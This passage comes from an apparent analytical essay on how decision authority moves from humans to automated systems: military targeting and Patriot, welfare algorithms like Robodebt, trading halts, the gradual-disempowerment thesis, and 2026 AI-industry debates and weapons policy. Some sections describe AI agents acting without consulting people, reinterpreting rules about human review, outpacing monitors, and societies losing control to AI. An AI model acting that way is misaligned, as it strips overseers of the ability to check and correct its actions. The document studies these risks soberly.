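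*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes how Patriot crews moved "by degrees" over 25 years from operating the system to supervising it, while their training still consisted largely of rote drills. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operators' training did not cover this. Units had a culture of "trusting the system without question". This supports the idea that authority can shift gradually, though it happened in one weapon system and commanders took some of the authority back.

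After the second shootdown the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. The units fired nothing more during the war. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, but none arrived after the order. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. The Army added oversight of firing decisions, taught crews to question the system's classifications and had them practise for situations like those of 2003. But it did not substantially lengthen training or keep crews in the job long enough to become expert. In later tests, crews still made similar mistakes when events did not follow the script. Hawley concluded that when a crew has had too little training, an automated system in effect runs without human control.

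### Levels of autonomy

In the second part of their essay, Annett and Giordano divide military AI into five levels and say what people should do at each.

| Level | What the system does | Human role | Main risk | Required safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Finds patterns and makes recommendations | Decides | Overconfidence in data | Check the output |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and predicts results | Decides with the system's help | Considering too few options | Question its assumptions |
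| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | Oversees and can intervene | Passive monitoring | Set points for intervention and enforced reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and carries out actions within a set mission | Designs and authorises in advance | Unclear responsibility | Built-in limits and clear accountability |
| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and acts in complex environments | Sets strategy, away from the action | Escalation and loss of clear command | Testing before use and limits in doctrine |

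Levels 1 and 2 put a human in the loop, level 3 puts one on the loop, and levels 4 and 5 mostly take people out of it. But these levels describe only formal roles. The officer who reviews targets stays at level 2 on paper even after she stops checking them, though by then the software's designers have more influence than she does over which targets get hit, as at level 4. Patriot in April 2003 had an automatic firing mode and launchers under manual control, so it doesn't fit neatly into any level.

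Annett and Giordano partly anticipate this problem, arguing that risk grows when people become less engaged, not simply when machines become more autonomous. They give no way to measure engagement, but one crude measure would be how often human review changes the outcome and how often those changes are right.

### Does a human in the loop help?

Hill and Gerras (2024), of the US Army War College, compare an officer working with fast AI to Lucy in the sitcom *I Love Lucy*. Lucy and a friend have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When they fall behind, they hide chocolates in their mouths and clothes. Their supervisor sees that no unwrapped chocolates got through and orders the belt sped up.

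Hill and Gerras expect officers to improvise in similar ways. An officer might approve many recommendations as a bundle, accept whatever the AI suggests, or change its settings without permission so that it handles more cases alone. Each of these clears the queue, so a commander who sees only the queue may conclude that the arrangement works. Hill and Gerras argue that a team of people and machines may do worse than a machine alone, even if their strengths differ, because the harm from waiting for a human can outweigh the benefit of the human's judgment. They think AI that makes lethal decisions by itself is probably inevitable, though they don't welcome it.

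Their argument is strongest when the enemy sets the pace, as in missile defence. In a bombing campaign, the attacker usually decides how many targets to strike each day and can choose fewer. Their evidence is also thin, mostly psychological theory, testimony about Lavender and the belt analogy. Two of their colleagues, Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf, drew nearly the opposite lesson from wargames. They warn in War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems* that machines can rush people into tactically efficient but strategically disastrous decisions, so leaders have to stay engaged.

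In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Davidovic (2026) argues that a human's final approval may mean little even when there is plenty of time. She is concerned with AI agents, built on language models, that combine data from many sensors. Suppose a radar measures a truck at 45 miles an hour while a camera measures 38. An agent may reasonably treat both readings as the same truck. If that is wrong, the officer giving final approval sees one truck where there are two, and she could study the display for an hour without discovering the mistake.

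Davidovic identifies four features that make these agents useful but also weaken human judgment. They can take the initiative, for example by redirecting a drone to collect more data without asking anyone. They interpret instructions, possibly including the rules about when to consult a person. They break a commander's goal into smaller goals and reorder them as circumstances change. And they remember earlier events, so they may respond differently to two situations that look the same to the officer.

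Davidovic compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police withheld a video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor signed the charge, but the missing video explains the mistake. Her minimum standard is that human judgment should help explain why a particular target was struck, and she thinks approval based on evidence that an agent selected does not meet it.

People also test these agents before use and could monitor them in combat. Davidovic argues that testing is too remote from the outcome once an agent can change its own plans. Monitoring would require a second AI to keep up with the first, and the human would then be judging whether the second AI works rather than whether the target is legitimate.

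Commanders have always depended on subordinates to select information for them, so by Davidovic's standard, much of ordinary command might seem to lack human judgment too. The best answer to this objection is probably that those subordinates are people, who make judgments themselves and can be held responsible for hiding evidence. A commander can also ask an AI agent what it left out, but its explanation may not match what produced the result. Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents, so her argument is mainly about systems they are likely to adopt soon.

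Human control can also make matters worse. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the right angle more reliably than they can (Kahn, 2025, *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*). But engineers can work out the right angle for a launch beforehand, whereas they often can't work out beforehand whether it is right to attack a person.

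### Making the check effective

Kahn thinks armed forces are unusually well placed to fix these problems, because they can control how their people train and use equipment. Hawley recommends exposing crews to difficult cases until they learn when to trust the system and when to look more closely. But he doubts that training can make anyone a reliable supervisor of a machine that almost never fails. The general who asked for his study of Patriot described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Training may help an officer who reviews targets every day more than it helps a crew that waits weeks for a single missile.

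Slower procedures would give people time to use their training. Annett and Giordano propose mandatory human checkpoints when an operation reaches a set level of escalation, and decision logs that others can audit. Commanders can slow some decisions more than others. If reviewers spend 30 minutes on each of the 20 riskiest recommendations out of 100 and 20 seconds on each of the others, the review takes about ten and a half hours, compared with 50 if every recommendation gets 30 minutes. If six of the ten errors are among those 20, the reviewers will catch between five and six errors on average, compared with eight in the full review. The result depends on choosing the right 20, and if software makes that choice, its mistakes can keep errors from getting careful review.

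A better interface can prompt people to think before they agree. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the most effective designs make users engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations can backfire if they are too simple or too demanding. One option is to hide the recommendation until the officer has recorded her own view, as the aircraft experiments did. She would need the original evidence, because seeing only what the software selected would not answer Davidovic's objection. The Patriot standby order shows that an extra step is useless if people don't understand what it does.

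Commanders could also test whether reviewers are paying attention. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A targeting staff could plant known errors among its software's recommendations, with a safeguard to stop anyone from acting on them, and count how many the reviewers catch. Those counts would replace the invented catch rates of 20% and 80% with measured ones, and a falling rate would show that reviewers were increasingly approving recommendations without checking them.

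## The same handover in government, markets and firms

Civilian organisations have also handed decisions to machines, and their staff can stop checking the software's recommendations too. Traders automate to act faster, as militaries do with missile defence, but governments and other firms mostly automate to save money or to handle more cases than their staff can.

### Public administration

Australia handed much of the work of deciding who had been overpaid benefits to very simple software. Its welfare agency had long compared the income that people on benefits reported every fortnight with their annual tax records, and staff looked into mismatches before demanding money back. In 2016, under a scheme now known as Robodebt, the government removed most of these staff checks. The software divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as her income for every fortnight. Suppose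 she earned A$26,000 in six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other six. The software would assume an income of A$1,000 a fortnight all year and conclude that she had hidden earnings while on benefits. She would then have to prove that she owed nothing, sometimes with payslips several years old.

Ministers expected large savings, and the agency went from handling about 20,000 cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week. In 2017, members of an appeals tribunal began rejecting debts calculated this way, but the government continued the scheme until late 2019, when it conceded a court case. By then it had unlawfully pursued more than 400,000 people. Courts could overrule the software, but this took years, and most people who received a demand never went to court.

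From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a program to score applications for childcare benefits by their risk of error or fraud, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials did not learn why the program had picked a file, and that not having Dutch nationality raised the score. The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Much of the harm came from very harsh rules for recovering money, which people, not the program, had written and applied.

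Police have made similar mistakes with facial recognition. In January 2020, officers in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, who was innocent, for stealing watches after software matched blurry shop footage to his old driving licence photo. Officers treated the match as an identification, though it was only a lead. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone.

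In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed Diella, an AI assistant on the government's website, as a minister. He said it would take over decisions about who wins public contracts, and presented this as a cure for corruption. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, called Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to embezzle public money.

By November 2026 the government was promising much less. Rama introduced a centralised system for public purchasing. According to Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the official account of the launch, technology will support every step but people will still make the decisions. Diella presented the system in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. The economy minister still described AI in procurement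 as a goal that autumn, and Albanian reports conflict on whether it would start in 2026 or 2027. Diella therefore seems to have no authority over decisions despite having a minister's title, unlike Robodebt, which had a great deal of authority.

### Financial markets

In share trading, people still usually choose the strategy, but they have handed over most decisions about the timing, size and price of trades to programs. A firm whose program reacts a thousandth of a second late may lose the trade to a rival, so no human can approve each order.

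On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, New York time, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the Flash Crash. The US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed it in a joint report that September. The crash began with futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
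| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-speed trading programs, which had been buying, sell too, and the price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The high-speed programs trade over 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's software automatically stops trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the futures price steadies |
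| About 2:47 | The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies reaches its low, almost 1,000 points (9%) below the previous day's close |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fund company had set its program to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The high-speed programs raised the volume by passing contracts back and forth, so the fund's program sold faster. If volume rose from 50,000 contracts a minute to 150,000, for example, the program's sales would rise from 4,500 to 13,500. The program finished selling in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same number of contracts, in which the company also took price and time into account, had lasted more than five hours.

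Some people stepped in, with mixed results. Many trading firms distrusted the prices they saw and withdrew from the market, which left some shares with almost no buyers. Computers then matched orders at prices ranging from one cent to $100,000 a share. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with misleading the market that day by placing large orders he meant to cancel. Economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

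In June 2010 regulators introduced a five-minute pause for any share in the S&P 500 that moved by 10% within five minutes. In 2013 they began replacing it with moving price limits, which for large companies are usually 5% above and below the share's recent average price. If a share stays at its limit for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. Regulators also tightened the rules for halting the whole market, which had required a fall of at least 10%, more than the Flash Crash reached. Now a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, except near the end of the day, and a fall of 20% stops it until the next day.

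These halts are also automatic, but they last long enough for people to think. They stopped the whole market four times in March 2020, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time. Halts can also backfire, as they did on 24 August 2015, when the exchanges halted individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times and traders struggled to price funds whose holdings had stopped trading.

Market halts do not protect a firm from its own software. In August 2012, a faulty program at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and cost the firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The staff had the authority to switch it off but did not understand what was wrong. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them.

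### Company management

Firms have handed decisions about junior workers to software much sooner than decisions about strategy. In 2019 The Verge published documents in which a lawyer for Amazon explained that software tracked warehouse workers' productivity and generated warnings and dismissals without a supervisor's input. Amazon said that supervisors could override it, but a supervisor who seldom does so has little control in practice. Automating these decisions clearly saves money for a company with hundreds of thousands of workers.

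European courts have begun to examine whether people really control the decisions they formally make. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that humans had played little more than a symbolic part in some of Uber's decisions to remove drivers from its app for suspected fraud. Later that year the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally decides. EU law restricts decisions that seriously affect someone and are made by machines alone, and these rulings mean that a firm cannot escape the restrictions just by adding a person who always agrees with the machine.

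AI agents have started to take on managers' work too. In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month, choosing products, setting prices and dealing with customers. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into discounts. Models have improved a great deal since. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September 2026. Writing code includes many small decisions about how a product works, but not the decision to build it.

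No well-documented case exists of AI agents running a large company without human managers. The law is one obstacle. In Delaware, where many American companies are registered, directors must be human, and they can dismiss an AI manager at any time. But the law does not require directors to understand the advice they approve, so a board could keep its formal powers long after it has stopped making the decisions.

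### The gradual disempowerment thesis

Kulveit and colleagues explain how a large number of such handovers could add up to a general loss of control. In their account, people influence institutions by voting, suing, protesting and choosing what to buy, but also by supplying things that institutions cannot do without, such as work, taxes and obedience. A government that ruins its workers loses revenue, and a firm that mistreats its staff struggles to hire. These incentives have helped keep institutions useful to people even when voters were not paying attention. AI that does the same work better or more cheaply would weaken those incentives.

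David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Once machines do all the work, he expects citizens to become a cost to the state, able to apply pressure only through activism. Governments that restrict civil liberties might then have an advantage over those that don't.

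Wages give people money to spend, and firms produce what people will pay for. If most income comes from machines and goes to their owners, firms will increasingly serve whoever controls the machines, including other firms. The state also depends on wages, since about half of tax revenue in rich countries comes from personal income taxes and social security contributions. A government that could fund itself by taxing a few AI companies would have less to lose by neglecting everyone else.

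Culture matters to the thesis because it shapes what people want and what they will put up with. Until recently, people created and passed on all stories, beliefs and customs, so ideas that badly harmed their holders tended to spread less. Machines can now write, recommend and discuss ideas, so an idea could spread because it holds attention or suits a company, even if it leaves people lonelier or less able to cooperate.

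Changes in one area make changes in the others easier. An AI company with large profits can pay for lobbying and media. The government may then loosen the rules to keep the company's tax revenue, and people who rely on AI for news and companionship may see nothing wrong with this. Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of influence could become permanent, because reversing it would take the economic and political influence they had already lost.

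### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Even a dictator needs other people to carry out orders. In October 1989 the East German authorities assembled thousands of armed police and soldiers in Leipzig but did not use them to stop a protest march, partly because local leaders and commanders did not want to risk a massacre. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Officials can also resist more quietly by delaying an order, leaking it or asking for it in writing.

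This gives the public some informal protection. A ruler who needs 10,000 soldiers to clear a city's streets has to consider what ordinary soldiers will accept. If machines do the work and he needs only 100 technicians, he can choose them for loyalty and pay them well. Replacing soldiers with machines could also let a small group seize power outright.

Engineers could try to build machines that refuse unlawful orders. These might refuse more reliably than a frightened conscript, but only if the people who control their software can't remove the refusal. A soldier's conscience is harder to change than software, and it varies from one soldier to another.

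### Objections and replies

Machines do not own companies or vote. Shareholders can replace a chief executive who gives too much away to AI, and voters can elect a government that taxes or bans it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that anyone this cautious would lose out to competitors. Votes also count only because officials and soldiers enforce the result. Some owners might still keep control while most people lose influence. That would be a bad outcome, but it would be an oligarchy rather than an AI takeover, because humans would still hold power.

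Oil states offer some evidence on whether governments neglect people they don't need. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI to oil wealth, which can fund a government without its citizens' work. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens a comfortable life but few political rights. Norway, however, was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo also found in 2011 that, over the long run, oil had not generally made countries less democratic. The comparison therefore gives reason to think AI could lead governments to neglect their citizens, but not enough to predict that it will. It also suggests that institutions built before the money arrives matter a great deal. Even oil states have needed human soldiers and police, so AI could reduce governments' dependence on their citizens more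 than oil did.

Another objection is that well-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what its users want, could defend people's interests. Someone who cannot follow a 2,000-page bill could have an AI read it, explain how it affects her and object on her behalf. Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that such agents could bargain for millions of people at once and settle conflicts that are now impractical to negotiate. This seriously challenges the thesis, because the competitive race that Kulveit and colleagues describe depends partly on people's inability to make and keep agreements.

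But AI that obeys its user does not necessarily protect the public. A company's lobbying agent would be aligned with the company, which could afford to run far more agents than a citizen could. Someone would also have to enforce any agreement the agents reached. Alignment would help most where courts and governments still treated people as equals, but according to the thesis, those institutions will weaken.

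Optimists also point out that AI could make everyone richer, but ordinary households could live much better and still have far less say in what firms produce or which politicians can afford to campaign. Suppose these households now receive 60 of every 100 units of income. If the economy grows tenfold and their share falls to 10%, they will receive 100 units instead of 60. They will be two-thirds richer, but their share of all spending will have fallen by five-sixths. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that inequality would rise steeply if machines replaced labour, unless governments taxed capital heavily and probably worldwide. Such a tax is possible, but only if voters still have the power to impose it.

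The record so far gives the sceptics some support. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued in a Harvard lecture in October 2026 that people who expect machines to displace humans have overestimated the pace. If someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, he said, they would probably have predicted much more unemployment and disempowerment than there is. According to the Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), which reports the lecture, Ball would change his mind if autonomous AI companies began to beat human ones. Many basic principles of liberalism might then "have to go out the window", he said.

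Robodebt and the trading halts also fit Jedlička's objection that people resist and reverse course. But according to the thesis, people will lose this ability after machines have replaced much of their work, which has not happened yet, so corrections made now are little evidence of what happens afterwards. Better tests would be whether wages fall as a share of income, whether governments come to depend on taxes from a few AI companies, and whether citizens of those countries then find it harder to win such reversals.

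The essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions the paper's starting assumption that institutions were still organised around human flourishing when AI arrived. If they had already stopped serving people, AI would be speeding up an older decline. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the paper's reasoning convincing, and writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that he knows of no good solution and that all the known options seem horrible.

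### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of leading AI companies argued in public over whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Some people in the industry had come to expect such a handover without wanting it. Ball called their view a "silent consensus" and said they agreed that the handover was inevitable, but not that it was good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI lab who said that rule by AI was not his preferred outcome, but he could see no other once superintelligence existed.

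At a New York Times conference that month, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). The Ukrainian site InternetUA reports that he rejected both an accidental and a deliberate handover. It also reports him saying that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, differed only on how to prevent one, given the pressures on the company and what its competitors might try.

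Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." He posted this after an Anthropic employee announced a proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI a thousand times more capable than they are, or of AI that improves itself without limits. IANS's *'Handover of society' to AI is risky as superintelligence is arriving* (2026) reports that he also called it "lazy thinking" to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is how to build it safely. He wanted the whole industry to change course.

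On 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) presented Altman's and Wang's remarks as a response to a view common inside Anthropic, though neither had named the company. Unnamed sources told Mills that some employees agreed that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he had said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

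Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He called handing governance to AI a terrible idea and wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He distinguished this from automating particular tasks. His view of AI that drives a car, designs a cancer drug or writes software from start to finish was "mixed" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He thought it could save many lives, but that society might need to slow or stop some uses to protect jobs, and to limit how far AI builds its own successors without human supervision.

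He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while doing nothing different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by Mills's article, which it had published. The Straits Times noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

The three men's stated positions are close. All three oppose letting AI govern society, and their companies all sell AI that does more and more work by itself. They also have commercial reasons to sound reassuring. Anthropic had gone public only the week before, and some AI leaders privately feared that talk of a handover was adding to a public backlash.

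Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, and resembles the one between choosing a war's aims and carrying out its strikes. It is harder to apply to administration, where a task such as calculating a welfare debt can also be an exercise of state power, as it was for hundreds of thousands of people under Robodebt. Kulveit and colleagues would add that society can lose control just by delegating enough tasks. Castro quotes a related fear from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People could then still hold every office but have little effective control.

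On 30 November, Altman and Brockman made a more specific proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei published an essay the same day asking for a "speed limit" on AI development. Such limits could make a sudden loss of control less likely. They would do less to stop people handing over decisions to the AI they already have, since Robodebt used a calculation as simple as dividing by 26.

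## Whether the handover can be stopped or taken back

The argument depends on the handover being hard to reverse, because many small grants of authority would not add up to a loss of control if people could easily take back any decisions that machines were making badly. Formal authority is often easy to take back, since one order can withdraw a machine's permission to fire, as Patriot crews found in 2003. But people take much longer to recover the ability to do the machine's work.

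### What makes a handover hard to reverse

A military force can end a training course in an afternoon, but rebuilding the skill it taught can take years. Suppose that 100 officers can plan air strikes without software, that 15% of those remaining leave each year, and that the force trains no replacements because software does the planning. After five years 44 of them remain, and after ten years 20. Those 20 are the only people who could teach the method, and they may not have practised it for years. If a good planner needs eight years of experience, the force will wait eight years after it restarts training for its first new one.

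Cutting staff also makes the handover harder to reverse. An army that used Maven to shrink its targeting staff would soon spend the savings on something else. To rebuild the staff, it would have to find the money, the posts and the people again.

Automated systems also come to depend on one another. Suppose one program finds 300 targets a day, another matches them with aircraft and a third schedules refuelling. If a commander gives only the matching back to people, who can handle 30 targets a day, 270 unmatched targets will pile up every day. She has to add people until they can keep pace, or fight at a tenth of the speed.

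A rival might not wait while she does this. In the two-state game, if only one state returns to human control, that state gets its worst result. It is weakest during the change, when it has switched off the machines and its people are still learning.

New organisations can increase the number of people whose careers depend on the machines. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the US military's 12th combatant command (a top-level operational headquarters) (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later an internal memo set deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Such a command might write better rules for autonomous weapons, but it is unlikely to recommend giving up the weapons.

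### Evidence on lost skills

The best-known recent evidence that people lose skills to AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to point out possible growths in the bowel. The doctors then used the AI on some dates but not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

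Chance probably doesn't explain the fall of six percentage points, which has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. But something other than lost skill may have contributed. The clinics recorded 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it in the earlier period. AI usually raises detection in randomised trials, so the patients or the working conditions had probably changed too.

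The study is most relevant to analysts who search drone video for tanks, because they also do a visual search. If the doctors lost skill, they lost it within three months while still doing almost half of their examinations without AI. An analyst who never works unaided would get even less practice. The study is a much weaker guide to planning or command, which involve other abilities. It also didn't test whether any lost skill returned once the doctors stopped using AI, which is what a force trying to reverse a handover would most need to know.

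A small study of pilots suggests which abilities people might lose first when they rely on automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. If soldiers are similar, a crew could look competent in a drill on operating a weapon manually and still be bad at working out what is happening around them.

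A draft US defence bill would make the Pentagon assess how AI affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills" (Liang 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

### Armed forces that went back

In the late 1990s the US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation, finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, because satellite navigation was far more accurate. The academy brought the subject back in 2015 because the Navy feared that an enemy could jam or hack the satellite signals. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, so instructors were still available, and sextants are cheap. The Navy also didn't have to give up satellite navigation, which its ships still use, with celestial navigation as a backup.

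The US Navy decided to bring back physical throttles on its destroyers after a fatal collision. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The crew had tried to divide the steering and engine controls between two touchscreen stations, but they moved the steering to the wrong one and thought they had lost steering. When they tried to slow down, they reduced power on only one side, which helped turn the ship into the tanker's path. Investigators criticised both the training and the design of the controls. In 2019 the Navy announced the return to physical throttles, which sailors had asked for in surveys.

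That reversal was possible because the harm was obvious and engineers could replace the faulty part. But it is weak evidence that people can take decisions back from machines, because the crew had always chosen the ship's course and speed, and the Navy only gave them a better way to carry out those choices.

The anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile is a more relevant example. In the 1980s a US warship could fire one towards an area where it expected a Soviet ship, and the missile would fly a search pattern until its radar found a target. Scharre reports in *Army of None* (2018) that officers were reluctant to use it because they couldn't be sure what it would hit. The Navy withdrew the missile in the 1990s, when the Soviet fleet was no longer a threat and giving it up carried little risk. After China built a large navy, the United States bought a new missile, LRASM, that can locate its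 target ship by itself when communications fail. A person still chooses the target before launch, so the Navy has restored only part of the autonomy that the Tomahawk had.

### The American rules on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. As the Arms Control Association observed, neither version clarifies what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means. In a 2018 paper for international talks on autonomous weapons, the US government explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise judgment without manual control, by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. On that reading, an officer who sends a drone to attack any tank in a certain valley has exercised judgment, even though the drone picks the tank.

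The directive is firmer about procedure. Unless a weapon is exempt, senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before troops receive it. They must repeat the process if the weapon's algorithms, missions or targets change substantially, according to AGORA's copy of *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*.

It is hard to tell whether this review has ever stopped a weapon. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the review. Perhaps no proposed weapon had been autonomous and lethal enough to require it, or perhaps officials had granted waivers. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review for urgent military need. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about specific weapons since then.

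On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year. The 2023 version still appears to be the latest public text. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision schedule. Yearly reviews could help officials tighten the rules after failures. But the order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), puts more weight on faster adoption and on removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. If the Pentagon enforces this requirement, it would come close to effective control.

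Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, objected to the timetable in a letter to Hegseth (Gallego, 2026). He warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might then stop American forces from using their bases. He added that an enemy might cause such an incident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had rushed into service.

Congress has considered writing firmer rules into law. The Senate committee's draft would require that people be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon record how it selected targets. Liang also reports that the draft would create a register of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would check that the weapons work against enemies who adapt, although the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. NOTUS's *The U.S.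 Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the bill does not detail what human judgment would look like. An operator could still approve each target without thinking, even if the weapon had every feature the draft requires.

The directive covers weapons, so it largely leaves out software such as Maven that recommends targets to people. A House committee's draft would extend the directive to mission planning, which an analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called a "big change". CSIS would go further and treat the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system. The omission of recommendation software probably matters more than the exact meaning of "appropriate", because armed forces have handed over far more work to such software than to weapons that fire by themselves.

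### Nuclear pledges

The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should maintain control over such decisions. Their statement was narrower than the American promise, which also covers the information that reaches the president. The joint statement doesn't provide for inspections, and neither country would let the other examine its command software.

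In October 2024 the Biden administration also issued guidance that barred US agencies from using AI to remove a human from these actions. Trump's June 2026 order rescinded the memorandum behind that guidance, along with the "associated guidance", so it seems to have lifted the bar too. The order called for a new policy and a classified annex, which may contain a similar rule. The rescission did not directly withdraw the 2022 promise or the joint statement with China.

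The Senate committee's draft would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban in a separate bill.

These pledges seem to have held so far, but they have been easy to keep, because a country whose missile submarines can survive an attack gains little by launching a few minutes sooner. Leaders would be under more pressure to automate if an enemy learned to find the submarines, or if new weapons left only a minute or two of warning.

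### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal.

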